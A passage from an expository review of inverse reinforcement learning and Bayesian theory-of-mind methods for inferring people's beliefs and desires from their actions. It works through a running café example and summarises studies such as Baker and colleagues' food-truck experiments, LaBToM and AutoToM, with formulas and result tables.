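A record can also lack things that the person did see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose Treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, someone using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes, even though the doctors may have been right every time. Benac and colleagues look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the experts' actions look optimal.

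For each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, they introduce an adjustment zₙ to stand for whatever the expert knew and the record lacks. They then solve:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σ distance(expert's action, optimal action given zₙ) ≤ ζ

Here ‖zₙ‖ is the size of the adjustment and ζ is the amount of mismatch Benac and colleagues will tolerate. In practice, the adjustment changes the reward rather than the observations, raising or lowering it for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded data, such as around the third month of treatment. They fix the form of this effect because otherwise they could make z a thousand times smaller and the effect per unit of z a thousand times stronger without changing any prediction.

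The first of two fitting phases uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function for all the episodes from the recorded data alone. The second keeps that reward function fixed and fits the adjustments, with a penalty on their size so that they explain only what the shared reward can't. "Optimal" allows for some noise here because the fitted policy uses softmax choice.

Benac and colleagues used 500 simulated expert runs for each of four tasks, in which they deliberately hid information. Three were navigation tasks, and the fourth was a cancer simulator in which the expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. They also used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure, during which clinicians gave fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither each hour.

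In the table, "match" is the share of expert actions that the fitted policy predicts, without and then with the adjustments. "Misfit" is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the policy assigns the expert's actions a higher probability. For navigation, the match covers only the places where the hidden information matters, because ordinary inverse reinforcement learning was almost perfect elsewhere.

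| Task and available information | Match | Misfit | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: one hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% → 99.6% | 183 → 32 | 1.2 |
| Navigation: one hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% → 98.4% | 1,079 → 305 | 1.1 |
| Navigation: two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% → 97.1% | 1,177 → 269 | 2.7 |
| Cancer: all but one variable | 93.7% → 97.7% | 1,291 → 477 | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% → 97.2% | 1,687 → 835 | 0.91 |
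| Cancer: time only | 87.9% → 96.3% | 1,988 → 1,226 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: everything recorded | 63.2% → 89.4% | 12,407 → 5,020 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% → 90.7% | 15,299 → 4,795 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% → 90.2% | 15,372 → 5,033 | 13.66 |

The sizes of the adjustments are the most informative result. Two hidden facts required an adjustment more than twice as large as one hidden fact did, while a single fact that controlled two turns required no larger an adjustment than a fact that controlled one turn. In intensive care, adding weak predictors to the record made almost no difference, but adding everything else cut the adjustment by more than half. The better match is less impressive, because the method fits a separate adjustment to each episode, and a large enough adjustment could reproduce any sequence of actions.

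The intensive-care result doesn't show that clinicians knew something the record lacks, because the method would also need large adjustments if they had made mistakes or disagreed about treatment. Benac and colleagues openly assume that the clinicians acted almost optimally, which is reasonable if you trust the clinicians more than the database. But the adjustments can't reveal what the missing information was.

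### The circularity

Judging whether an action was voluntary, or what the person noticed, already requires guesses about their beliefs and desires. An observer calls Maya's fall an accident partly because few people want to fall over in a doorway. The same fall by a footballer in the penalty area is more suspicious, because he may want a penalty. Judgements about perception also depend on assumptions about desires. The 17% probability that Maya noticed the notice assumed that A was worth 2 to her when open. If it was worth only 1, going there would be less attractive even if she had missed the notice, and the probability that she noticed it would be 31%.

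The observer can estimate labels, beliefs and desires together by giving a probability to each combination. Later evidence can then correct an early guess. If Maya reaches the door, reads the notice and turns round at once, she had probably missed it before and wanted A to be open. An observer who had already recorded the notice as seen couldn't draw that conclusion.

Joint estimation needs far more computation. If Maya may or may not have noticed each of 20 things, there are about a million combinations, even before the observer considers her beliefs and desires. Joint estimation also makes bad explanations easier to defend. If the observer can dismiss any inconvenient action as a slip and assume she missed any inconvenient fact, almost any desire will fit what she did. Allowing for consistent errors in her reasoning adds still more possibilities. The answer then depends heavily on the prior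 probabilities of slips and inattention. The observer can estimate these separately, for example by counting how often people trip on that doorstep or by asking customers who have just walked past the notice whether they saw it.

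## Extend the record to situations not yet observed

Suppose an observer knows exactly what Maya perceived and chose on 40 mornings. If mornings can differ in twenty yes-or-no ways, such as whether it is raining or whether she is late, there are about a million kinds of morning, and the record covers at most 40 of them. A policy has to give her action for every kind, and what the observer assumes she would do in the unobserved ones affects which desires fit.

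For example, Maya might have gone to Café A on all 40 mornings, each time believing it was open with probability 0.9. If she is a strict utility maximiser, the observer can infer only that going to A when it is open is worth more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, on the scale where Café B is worth 1. Nobody has seen what she does when the probability is only 0.5, so the observer has to predict it. She would still go to A if it is worth more than 2, but would switch to B if it is worth between 1.11 and 2.

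### Predicting first or explaining first

One approach is to predict what the person would do in every situation, then look for beliefs and desires that explain the predicted policy. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers the extreme case, a complete table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to use it to work out what they want. He expects ordinary progress in AI to make people's behaviour fairly predictable, so he wants to know what problem would remain after that.

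The other approach infers beliefs and desires from the record and uses them to make the predictions. If A is worth 1.5 to Maya when open and B is worth 1, she will go to B when the chance that A is open is 0.5, because 0.5 × 1.5 is less than 1.

The two approaches can give different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose A is now always open, and Maya goes there for the almond croissants. Going to A is worth 1.8 to her with croissants and 0.8 without them, B is still worth 1, and β = 3. For a year, she goes to A on 92% of mornings. Then the baker leaves, and Maya reads on a sign that there will be no more croissants.

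An observer who knows what the croissants are worth to her, perhaps from mornings early in the year when they had sold out, predicts that she will now go to A only 35% of the time. An observer who relies on her past behaviour predicts about 92%, because tomorrow looks much like every other morning. Suppose that habit takes her to A on 90% of mornings for the next month. The second observer's prediction was much closer than the first's. But if he explains her behaviour as softmax choice, he will conclude that A is worth 1.73 without croissants and that the croissants added only 0.07. They really added 1, as the first observer knew.

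Habits like this are common. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats continued. Gershman and colleagues also showed 264 people a figure who repeatedly took the same route between work and home. A shortcut then opened. After seeing the old route twice, 94% predicted that the figure would take the shortcut, and after seeing it eight times, 86% did. People are less flexible than these predictions suggest. In an earlier study of virtual mazes, most participants overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

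The second observer could do better by predicting more of Maya's behavior. She may start going to B after a month, or say, if someone asks, that she doesn't know why she still goes to A. A complete policy would include this evidence of habit, but using it requires a planner that allows for habits. Even a fully known policy doesn't determine her desires. As Christiano points out, a perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI do no more than imitate them, so an AI that copied Maya would keep walking to A.

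Explicit beliefs and desires also let an observer ask what would happen if one of them changed. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a model that predicts where simulated pedestrians are going from their path so far and their inferred desires and beliefs about which places are open. When the researchers edited the inferred beliefs to mark a place as closed, the model gave it a lower probability as a destination, though the effect was complicated. A similar model without explicit beliefs and desires predicted about as well but couldn't be edited in the same way. However, the researchers trained their model on the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which aren't available for real people.

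### Extrapolating from similar situations

The simplest way to predict what people will do in a new situation is to assume they will do what they, or others, did in similar ones. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices made in 160 psychology experiments. All fourteen predicted the choices of new people in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so in eighteen unfamiliar experiments. Hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback removed about 76% of what the models had learned, so they weren't simply continuing patterns in people's earlier choices.

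A model with a utility function may extrapolate more reliably. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared how well two economic models and two flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted the guaranteed sum of money that people would consider as good as a given gamble. When they trained and tested each method on the same group of people, the algorithms were slightly more accurate for most groups.

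They then tested the methods on new groups, dividing each error by roughly the best achievable error for that group. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model in which people distort probabilities, and 6.42 for one of the algorithms. But the methods did equally well when every group had faced the same gambles. The economic models therefore helped to predict behavior in new choices rather than by new people, and the blanks in Maya's policy are new choices.

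### Predicting people with small programs

Another approach is to look for a short program that reproduces the person's behaviour. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model a short record of observations and actions and has it write 30 candidate Python programs. It then weights them by Bayes' rule:

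P(program | record) ∝ P(program) · Π P(action | observation, program)

The symbol Π means multiplying together the probabilities of all the recorded actions. The prior is the probability that the language model gave to writing that program. Each program predicts one action at each step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, the predicted action gets 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.02, so one wrong prediction makes a program 45 times less probable relative to one that was right. To predict the next action, the method adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible action.

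Ten people acted out routines in a small grid world, such as patrolling the walls or moving pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on scripted agents in the grid and on AI agents doing simulated housework. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three small language models. AutoToM infers beliefs and goals before predicting actions.

| Whose actions | ROTE | Asking a language model directly | AutoToM |
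|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Housework agents, next step | 54% | 33% | 5% |

This is weak evidence against inferring beliefs and goals first, because both rival methods predicted people's actions little better than chance. Guessing at random among the grid's six actions would score about 17%, and AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models. But ROTE's result for people is impressive, because ROTE was about as accurate as human observers. Humans were better at predicting goal-directed routines, while ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive ones. Its programs also predicted scripted agents in a new grid better than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original grid.

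Shorter programs generally predicted better, which supports the preference for simplicity. But the shortest program for Maya's year might be "go to A", which contains nothing about croissants. The speed prior in Freeman's algorithm also favours simplicity, but every explanation has to include beliefs and a utility function.

### Finding desires that carry over

Inferring desires first doesn't remove the need to extrapolate. Suppose A also has a window seat Maya likes, and both the seat and croissants were available on every recorded morning. The record shows only that the two together are worth 1.8. If neither can have a negative value, A without croissants could be worth anything from 0 to 1.8.

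*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways to choose. The first is to pick any reward function that fits, which might be one where the seat is worth 1.8 and she should go to A. The second is to minimise the worst possible loss. She could lose up to 1 by going to A and up to 0.8 by going to B, so this method picks B. The third is to average over the reward functions that fit. If every value from 0 to 1.8 is equally likely, the seat's average value is 0.9, and this method also picks B. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, but they show that giving equal weight to every reward function in a fixed range can make some policies more likely than others before anyone observes any behaviour. They propose priors that avoid this bias.

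It would be better to watch Maya on a morning when the croissants have sold out but the seat is free. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an algorithm to choose such situations. An expert demonstrates a task in a series of environments selected by the algorithm, where actions have different effects but the expert's reward function stays the same. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the algorithm learns the weights.

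The algorithm first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the weights. For each environment, it then calculates how much the best behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly. With a single unknown weight, it would compare environments by this ratio:

gain = information the environment would add / information already collected

With many weights, the algorithm makes the same comparison for every combination of them and picks the environment that would reveal the most about a combination that is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues proved that, after the first phase, doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the loss from acting on the inferred reward. In an environment outside the available set, acting on that reward may also produce an error that no number of demonstrations can remove. For instance, if croissants and the window seat always come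 together, watching Maya for longer won't show how much she values each.

They tested the method with 100 demonstrations from ten small simulated environments, then measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. The training environments differed from one another either by similar amounts or by very uneven amounts.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
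| Trying each in turn, then choosing actively | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Trying each in turn throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |

The last two rows show that inferring desires first can be worse than copying the expert. With only one environment to learn from, the inferred reward carried over less well. Inference was much better when the demonstrations covered several environments that differed to a similar degree.

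In a second test, with 100 mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as trying each maze in turn did with 100. The algorithm often picked mazes where the expert could not reach the goal. The expert wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. But the environments were small, and the main results assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of noise, which Maya's habit would violate.

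### Values that a person has never shown

People care about many things they have never had a chance to act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting these values the value generalisation problem. His example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one. Statistics can help predict some values, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like a new band. Statistics work less well when a value depends on someone's personal circumstances, and he thinks they can't work for outcomes that have never happened before.

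His solution is to infer values from other values. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, an observer can infer that she wants to avoid flu, then predict that she would welcome other ways of avoiding it. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o) plus its effect on every other outcome x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

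This is a shorter form of his formula, and the probabilities in it are the person's own. Suppose Miriam thinks a scorpion in her bedroom would raise her chance of a bad sting from 0 to 0.2, and a sting is worth 50 less to her than no sting. If she doesn't otherwise mind scorpions, having one in the room is worth −50 × 0.2 = −10 to her.

De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning misses these connections. It might infer that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and so fail to learn that she wants to avoid flu. *GIFT* (2026) raises the related problem that a robot's learned reward may give arbitrary values to unfamiliar states, and proposes grounding the reward in the person's high-level intent.

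De Font-Reaulx's argument is convincing for scorpions and for many new kinds of catastrophe, because they threaten things that almost everyone wants. It is less helpful for things people value for their own sake, such as a new style of music. It also depends on knowing what the person believes, and those beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone who wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless, but does not answer.

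### When behaviour expresses confusion

A complete policy also covers situations where a person would have no idea what to do. Suppose a stranger shows Maya a machine that can edit her memories and gives her one minute to press one of two buttons. She might press the left one because she panicked or because it was closer. An observer who correctly predicted this and then inferred a desire from it would be wrong about what she wants.

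This objection is most serious for the approach that predicts first, because that approach treats confused behaviour as evidence. But inferring desires first could attribute a definite preference about memory editing to Maya when she has none. Christiano thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of what a person wants isn't well defined than to answer it.

One reply is to assume a lower β in unfamiliar situations. If β is 3, a single choice of left favours "she prefers left by 1" over "she prefers right by 1" by 20 to 1. If β is 0.3, the ratio is only 1.35 to 1. As with slips, the observer should judge which situations are confusing before seeing the choices.

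De Font-Reaulx's method is another reply, because it doesn't depend on what the person would do in the strange situation. Someone who froze at the sight of a scorpion would look indifferent to it, but an observer could still infer from their fear of being stung that they wanted it gone.

An AI could also stay within familiar areas. Christiano thinks simple models of human error may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city. Staying within familiar areas would avoid much of the problem, but it would rule out many of the things people might want an AI for. As de Font-Reaulx notes, the more outcomes an AI can affect, the more of a person's values it needs to predict.

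A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested protecting a person's ability to choose when their preference is unclear, even if this predictably satisfies their preferences less well. For Maya, that could mean leaving her memories alone and giving her more than a minute to decide.

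## Compute beliefs and desires together

Once an observer has a record of what Maya perceived and did, they can look for the beliefs and desires that explain her actions. Neither can be inferred without the other, so the standard method tests them in pairs.

### The algorithm

A candidate explanation combines one starting belief with one utility function. The observer works through the candidates like this:

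1. List the candidates and give each one a prior probability.
2. Update each candidate's belief with the person's estimated perceptions, using Bayes' rule, so that the candidate has a belief for every moment in the record.
3. Plan under each candidate. At every moment, find the expected utility of each action for someone with that belief and those desires, counting what they could go on to do afterwards.
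4. Score the actions. Softmax choice turns the expected utilities into probabilities. Take the probability of the action the person really chose at each moment, and multiply these together.
5. Multiply each candidate's score by its prior, then scale the results to add up to 1.

The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to every combination of beliefs and desires in the light of the evidence. If u is the utility function, and bₜ, oₜ and aₜ are the person's belief, perception and action at time t, then:

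P(u, b₀…b_T | actions, perceptions) ∝ P(u, b₀) · Π P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, oₜ) · P(aₜ | bₜ, u)

The first factor is the prior, the second is the belief update, and the third covers planning and softmax choice. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, each perception leads to exactly one new belief, so the second factor is 1 for that belief and 0 for every other. The observer then has to infer only the starting belief, because the later beliefs follow from it and the perceptions. Later actions can still change the observer's estimate of the starting belief.

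Often the observer doesn't know the state of the world either. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, studied observers who watch a player search closed boxes for keys. Their posterior covers the player's goal g, the player's beliefs and the states of the world s:

P(g, b₀…b_T, s₀…s_T | a, o) ∝ P(g) · P(s₀) · P(b₀ | s₀) · Π P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · P(bₜ | sₜ, bₜ₋₁) · P(aₜ | bₜ, g) · P(oₜ | sₜ)

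Here oₜ is what the observer sees, and the player's own perceptions are part of the belief update. This version lets the observer learn about the world from the player. If she looks into a box that the observer can't see into and then walks away, the box was probably empty. All the candidates share one rule for how actions change the world, so none of them describes a player who is wrong about that rule.

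### One visit to Café A

Suppose Maya thinks Café A is open with probability p, which is either 0.2 or 0.8. Going to A when it is open is worth u to her, which is either 1.5 or 4. Going to Café B is worth 1, β is 5, and the observer starts by treating all four combinations as equally likely. The probability that she goes to A is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(p · u − 1)))

This is the softmax formula for two options, rearranged. One morning, she goes to A.

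| Belief and desire | Expected utility of A | Chance she goes to A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, u = 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| p = 0.2, u = 4 | 0.8 | 0.269 | 0.133 |
| p = 0.8, u = 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.731 | 0.360 |
| p = 0.8, u = 4 | 3.2 | about 1 | 0.493 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the chance in the third column divided by the column's total, 2.03. Adding the two rows with u = 4 gives a probability of 0.63 that A is worth 4 to her, up from 0.5. The probability that she thought A was likely to be open rises more, to 0.85.

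Now suppose the observer knows that Maya has just read a notice saying that A opens only one morning in five. This fixes p at 0.2 and leaves only the first two rows. The probability that u is 4 becomes 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.029), or 0.90.

The same visit is much stronger evidence about her desires here. At p = 0.2, going to A is a poor bet with either desire, but it is a much smaller mistake if A is worth 4, so softmax choice makes the visit about nine times as probable as it would be with the other desire. At p = 0.8, she would probably go to A with either desire, so the visit favours u = 4 by only 1.4 to 1. An observer who doesn't know p gives 15% of the probability to p = 0.2 and 85% to p = 0.8, so the answer of 0.63 is a weighted average of 0.90 and 0.58, the results for those two beliefs. Statisticians call this effect explaining away, because a confident belief can explain the visit without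 a strong desire.

The observer should therefore keep all four posteriors rather than one summary for p and another for u. If she later learns that p was 0.2, she can calculate the correct answer of 0.90 from the four posteriors, whereas she would get 0.63 from the summaries.

The answer of 0.90 also depends heavily on β. With β = 1 it would be 0.58, and with β = 20 it would be over 0.999. If Maya were a strict utility maximiser, she would never go to A at p = 0.2 with either desire, so both candidates would have zero probability and Bayes' rule would give no answer.

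### When beliefs change along the way

The second step of the algorithm matters when the person learns something during the recorded period. Suppose Maya starts two mornings with the same belief. On the first, she goes to B. On the second, she sees a man leaving A with a fresh cup of coffee, which is 16 times as probable if A is open as if it is closed, and she goes to A.

Seeing the cup raises p to 0.8 if it was 0.2, and to 0.98 if it was 0.8. The algorithm uses the original belief to score the first choice and the updated belief to score the second. It assigns a probability of 0.85 to the hypothesis that Maya initially doubted that A was open. This is a natural reading of her behaviour, since she stayed away until she saw evidence that A was open.

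An observer who left out the update would have to treat one of the two choices as almost a mistake. He would give the pair of choices a quarter of the probability and put the chance that she began with doubts at only 0.53.

### Planning when the person doesn't know everything

In the café example, planning takes one multiplication, but someone searching for a key has to plan where to look first and what to do if the key isn't there. Computing this plan exactly for every candidate is slow.

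As a shortcut, Ying and colleagues calculate, for each place the key might be, how far the player would have to travel if she knew it was there. They then average these distances, weighting each by how likely she thinks that place is. Suppose she stands midway between two boxes, each three steps away, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the key is in the left one. If she steps left, the whole trip takes 3 steps if the key is in the left box and 5 if it is in the right, an average of 3.6. Stepping right gives an average of 4.4. With β at 2.8, the value that best fitted their data, she steps left about 90% of the time.

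The shortcut assumes that the player will find out where the key is right after this step, so it assigns no value to a detour made only to look at something. Baker and colleagues' 2011 food-truck model instead estimated the value of each action across a grid of possible beliefs. This takes longer but accounts for actions taken to gain information.

Suppose a student values lunch from the Korean truck at 60 and lunch from the Mexican truck at 100, and each step he walks subtracts 1 from the value of his trip. He can see the Korean truck. Looking around a corner for the Mexican truck would add 10 steps, whatever he finds. He gains 40 if it is there, so the detour is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of that is above 10/40, or 25%. If the detour adds 20 steps, he must think the chance is above 50%. An observer should therefore infer a more confident belief, a stronger desire or both from a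 longer detour. Baker and colleagues found that people's judgements varied with distance in this way.

### Experiments with mazes and food trucks

Cognitive scientists tested these models against human judgements. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) began with a version that infers only goals. They showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of several objects. In the model, the figure can see the whole maze and receives a penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so the figure tends to take a short route.

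The paper opens with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the same destination, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Baker and colleagues compared models with different priors over goals that roughly matched these explanations. In one model, the figure has a single fixed goal; in another, the goal can change on the way; and in a third, the figure can have a subgoal that it must reach first.

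The choice of prior can make a large difference. Suppose a figure takes ten steps towards one door and then two towards another, and each step is twice as probable if it leads towards the figure's goal. If the goal is fixed, the odds still favour the first door by 256 to 1. If there is a 10% chance that the goal switches before each step, the odds are about even. In the limiting case, only the latest movement matters. Baker and colleagues used this case as a simple rival model that relies on motion cues instead of planning.

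In three experiments, they asked people to judge the figure's goal as it moved, to judge an earlier goal in hindsight, and to predict what it would do next. They concluded that people's inferences were approximately rational and that people could attribute different kinds of goals. But they assumed in these models that the figure's beliefs were correct, so the experiments could not test whether people infer beliefs and desires together.

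The food-truck experiment of 2011 tested this directly, using scenes like those in the 2017 experiment. The campus had two parking spots and up to two of three possible trucks. A building might hide one of the spots from the student, and shading showed viewers which parts of the campus he couldn't see. After watching his path, they used scales from 1 to 7 to rate how much he liked each truck and what he had thought was in the hidden spot before he set off.

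The model used seven possible values for each truck, from −20 to 100, which makes 343 utility functions, and combined these functions with a grid of starting beliefs. It also included a small chance that the student failed to notice something in plain view. Baker and colleagues compared it with two simpler models, and the table gives each model's correlation with the average human ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
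|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| The student always knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The student has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The second simpler model does badly when the student walks to the corner, sees which truck is there and turns back. The model never updates his beliefs, so it can explain his path only by giving him a very odd belief from the start.

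The experiment was small, with 17 participants from an MIT volunteer pool. Baker and colleagues excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. They also excluded the scenes that stopped halfway, because many participants found them confusing, leaving 54 of the 78 scenes. Most of the model's largest errors came from a few paths that make no sense under any combination of belief and desire, because a shorter way to check the hidden spot was always available. Participants still had to interpret these paths, and their interpretations differed from the model's.

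The 2017 experiment by Baker and colleagues gave similar correlations. Its model also infers percepts, meaning what the actor saw, jointly with beliefs and desires.

In both experiments, the model matched people's judgements of desires better than their judgements of beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that beliefs are harder to infer from actions than desires are. When someone reaches for a glass, the movement shows that they want a drink, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it. Children also seem to learn to infer goals well before they can reliably infer false beliefs.

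### Agreement with observers

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about the actor. If Maya hurries into A to use the toilet, the model and the people watching may both wrongly infer that she wanted coffee.

In his 2012 doctoral thesis, Baker wrote that the theory assumes observers expect people to plan and act rationally, not that people always do. It also assumes that observers practise "explanation by rationalization", attributing whatever mental states make the behaviour look most sensible. A good model of observers should therefore make the same mistakes they do. Those mistakes belong in a theory of how people judge one another, but they are a weakness in an AI trying to find out what Maya wants. A model's agreement with people is still some evidence of accuracy, since we understand each other well enough to cooperate every day, but nobody has measured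 how accurately we infer beliefs and desires in general.

In a simulation, researchers know what each simulated person believes. Doering and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated pedestrians who could choose among 24 places and wrongly believed that up to five of them were closed. The network was right about 76% of the pedestrians' beliefs about whether places were open, but most of those beliefs were that an open place was open. Its F1 score for false beliefs, which combines how many it found with how many of its guesses were right, was only 33%. When the researchers removed the part of the network that inferred beliefs, its score for predicting destinations fell by no more than one percentage point. So a system can predict well where people go and still infer their beliefs poorly.

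Doering and colleagues also used Bayesian inverse planning to infer where the pedestrians were going. Their version used a good model of how the pedestrians walked and information about which places each had visited before. It chose the right destination 35% of the time when given half the path, 68% when given nine-tenths, and 93% when given all of it. The early mistakes happened because several destinations often lie in the same direction, not because the planner was bad.

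### The cost of more candidates

The café example has four candidates, but a realistic problem can have billions. Ying and colleagues represent a belief as three equal parts that the player divides among the possible states of the world. With two possible states, she can give the first a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For n states and k parts, the number of beliefs is:

(n + k − 1)! / (k! · (n − 1)!)

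They then combine every belief with every goal and every possible state. With four goals and three parts, the totals are:

| Possible states | Starting beliefs | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 120 |
| 10 | 220 | 8,800 |
| 100 | 171,700 | 68,680,000 |
| 1,000 | 167,167,000 | about 669 billion |

Dividing probability into three parts is also very coarse. If a player is 90% sure that the key is in a particular box, the observer has to treat them as either two-thirds sure or certain. With ten states, using ten parts instead of three raises the number of possible beliefs from 220 to 92,378. The observer may also need to plan again at every step for each candidate.

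Sampling reduces this work. In sequential Monte Carlo, the observer might draw 1,000 candidates from the prior and adjust their weights after each action. She drops those that have become very improbable and copies those that explain the behaviour well. If the final 1,000 were independent draws from the posterior, her estimate of a probability near 0.63 would typically be off by about 0.015, however many candidates there were in total.

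But sampling can miss the right explanation. A candidate with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being absent from the first 1,000 draws, and the observer can't give weight to an explanation she never considered. Drawing candidates that suit the situation works better. If someone is carrying plates from a cupboard to a table, it makes sense to start with the possibility that he is setting it for dinner.

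Large language models have learned a lot of this common sense. Researchers have used them to propose candidate mental states, to estimate how probable an action would be under each one, and to translate between ordinary language and the inference model's formal terms. According to Liao and colleagues, an early system called BIP-ALM used a language model to estimate the probabilities of actions, and another, LIMP, used one to reason about social interactions. In both, researchers had to specify which mental states to consider.

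*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a person and a robot building something together. Each sees the target structure from a different side, and the robot has to infer the person's version. A language model predicts what the person would do for each possible target, then compares the predictions with what the person did. This avoids calculating an optimal plan for every target.

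A language model used in this way predicts what someone with a given goal would typically do, rather than what a utility maximiser would do. Its predictions may include some common habits and mistakes, which could make them more realistic. But what the model treats as typical comes from its training, and nobody has written down the assumptions as they would for a planner.

### Beliefs described in words

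Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Ying and colleagues' system, language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind (LaBToM), keeps an explicit planner and uses a language model only to translate English sentences about beliefs into formal ones. The system then uses the joint posterior to judge how plausible each sentence is.

Each belief word corresponds to a minimum probability. The player thinks a key "might" be in box 1 if she gives that a probability of at least 0.20. The threshold is 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". Suppose three candidate beliefs remain, with posteriors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give box 1 probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. "She thinks the key might be in box 1" is true under the first two, so its probability is 0.8. "She believes the key is in box 1" is true under none of them, so its probability is 0. The observer can therefore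 be confident that the player is unsure, which a single probability for box 1 couldn't represent. LaBToM's final rating also accounts for how plausible the sentence was beforehand, on the assumption that people rate a claim by the evidence for it.

To test this, Ying and colleagues made 20 animated puzzles in which a player looks in boxes for keys that unlock doors, to reach one of four gems. They asked 42 people to write sentences about what the player believed. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. One group rated sentences about the player's current beliefs, and the other rated those about her beliefs at the start.

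| Model | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| LaBToM with a player who only tries to move closer to the gem | 0.40 |
| LaBToM with a player who knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 |

The best version of GPT-4o gave high ratings to many sentences that people thought unlikely, even though it received pictures, a detailed description of events and people's ratings of the other sentences about the same puzzle. In one puzzle, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and comes back towards box 3. People became less confident that she had ever thought box 3 was empty, because she might only have thought it less promising than box 2. LaBToM's ratings changed in the same way.

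The comparison gives LaBToM some advantage because Ying and colleagues chose the word thresholds and β to fit the human ratings. They report that their findings held even when they deliberately set the parameters badly. The language models used for comparison are also from 2024, and later ones are much better at related tasks.

### AutoToM

Someone had to tell LaBToM that the player has goals and beliefs, that the boxes may contain keys, and how she moves. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, hand this work to a language model so that the method can answer questions about an ordinary story. AutoToM works in a loop:

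1. The language model extracts the events and actions from the story, and proposes the fewest mental states needed to answer the question.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each mental state, such as "she thinks the milk is oat milk", and discards the implausible ones.
3. It estimates the probability of each link, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal.
4. Ordinary arithmetic combines these estimates into a posterior.
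5. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or an earlier event and tries again.

To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, AutoToM gives each model M a score for the question q:

U(M, q) = −H − α · |M|

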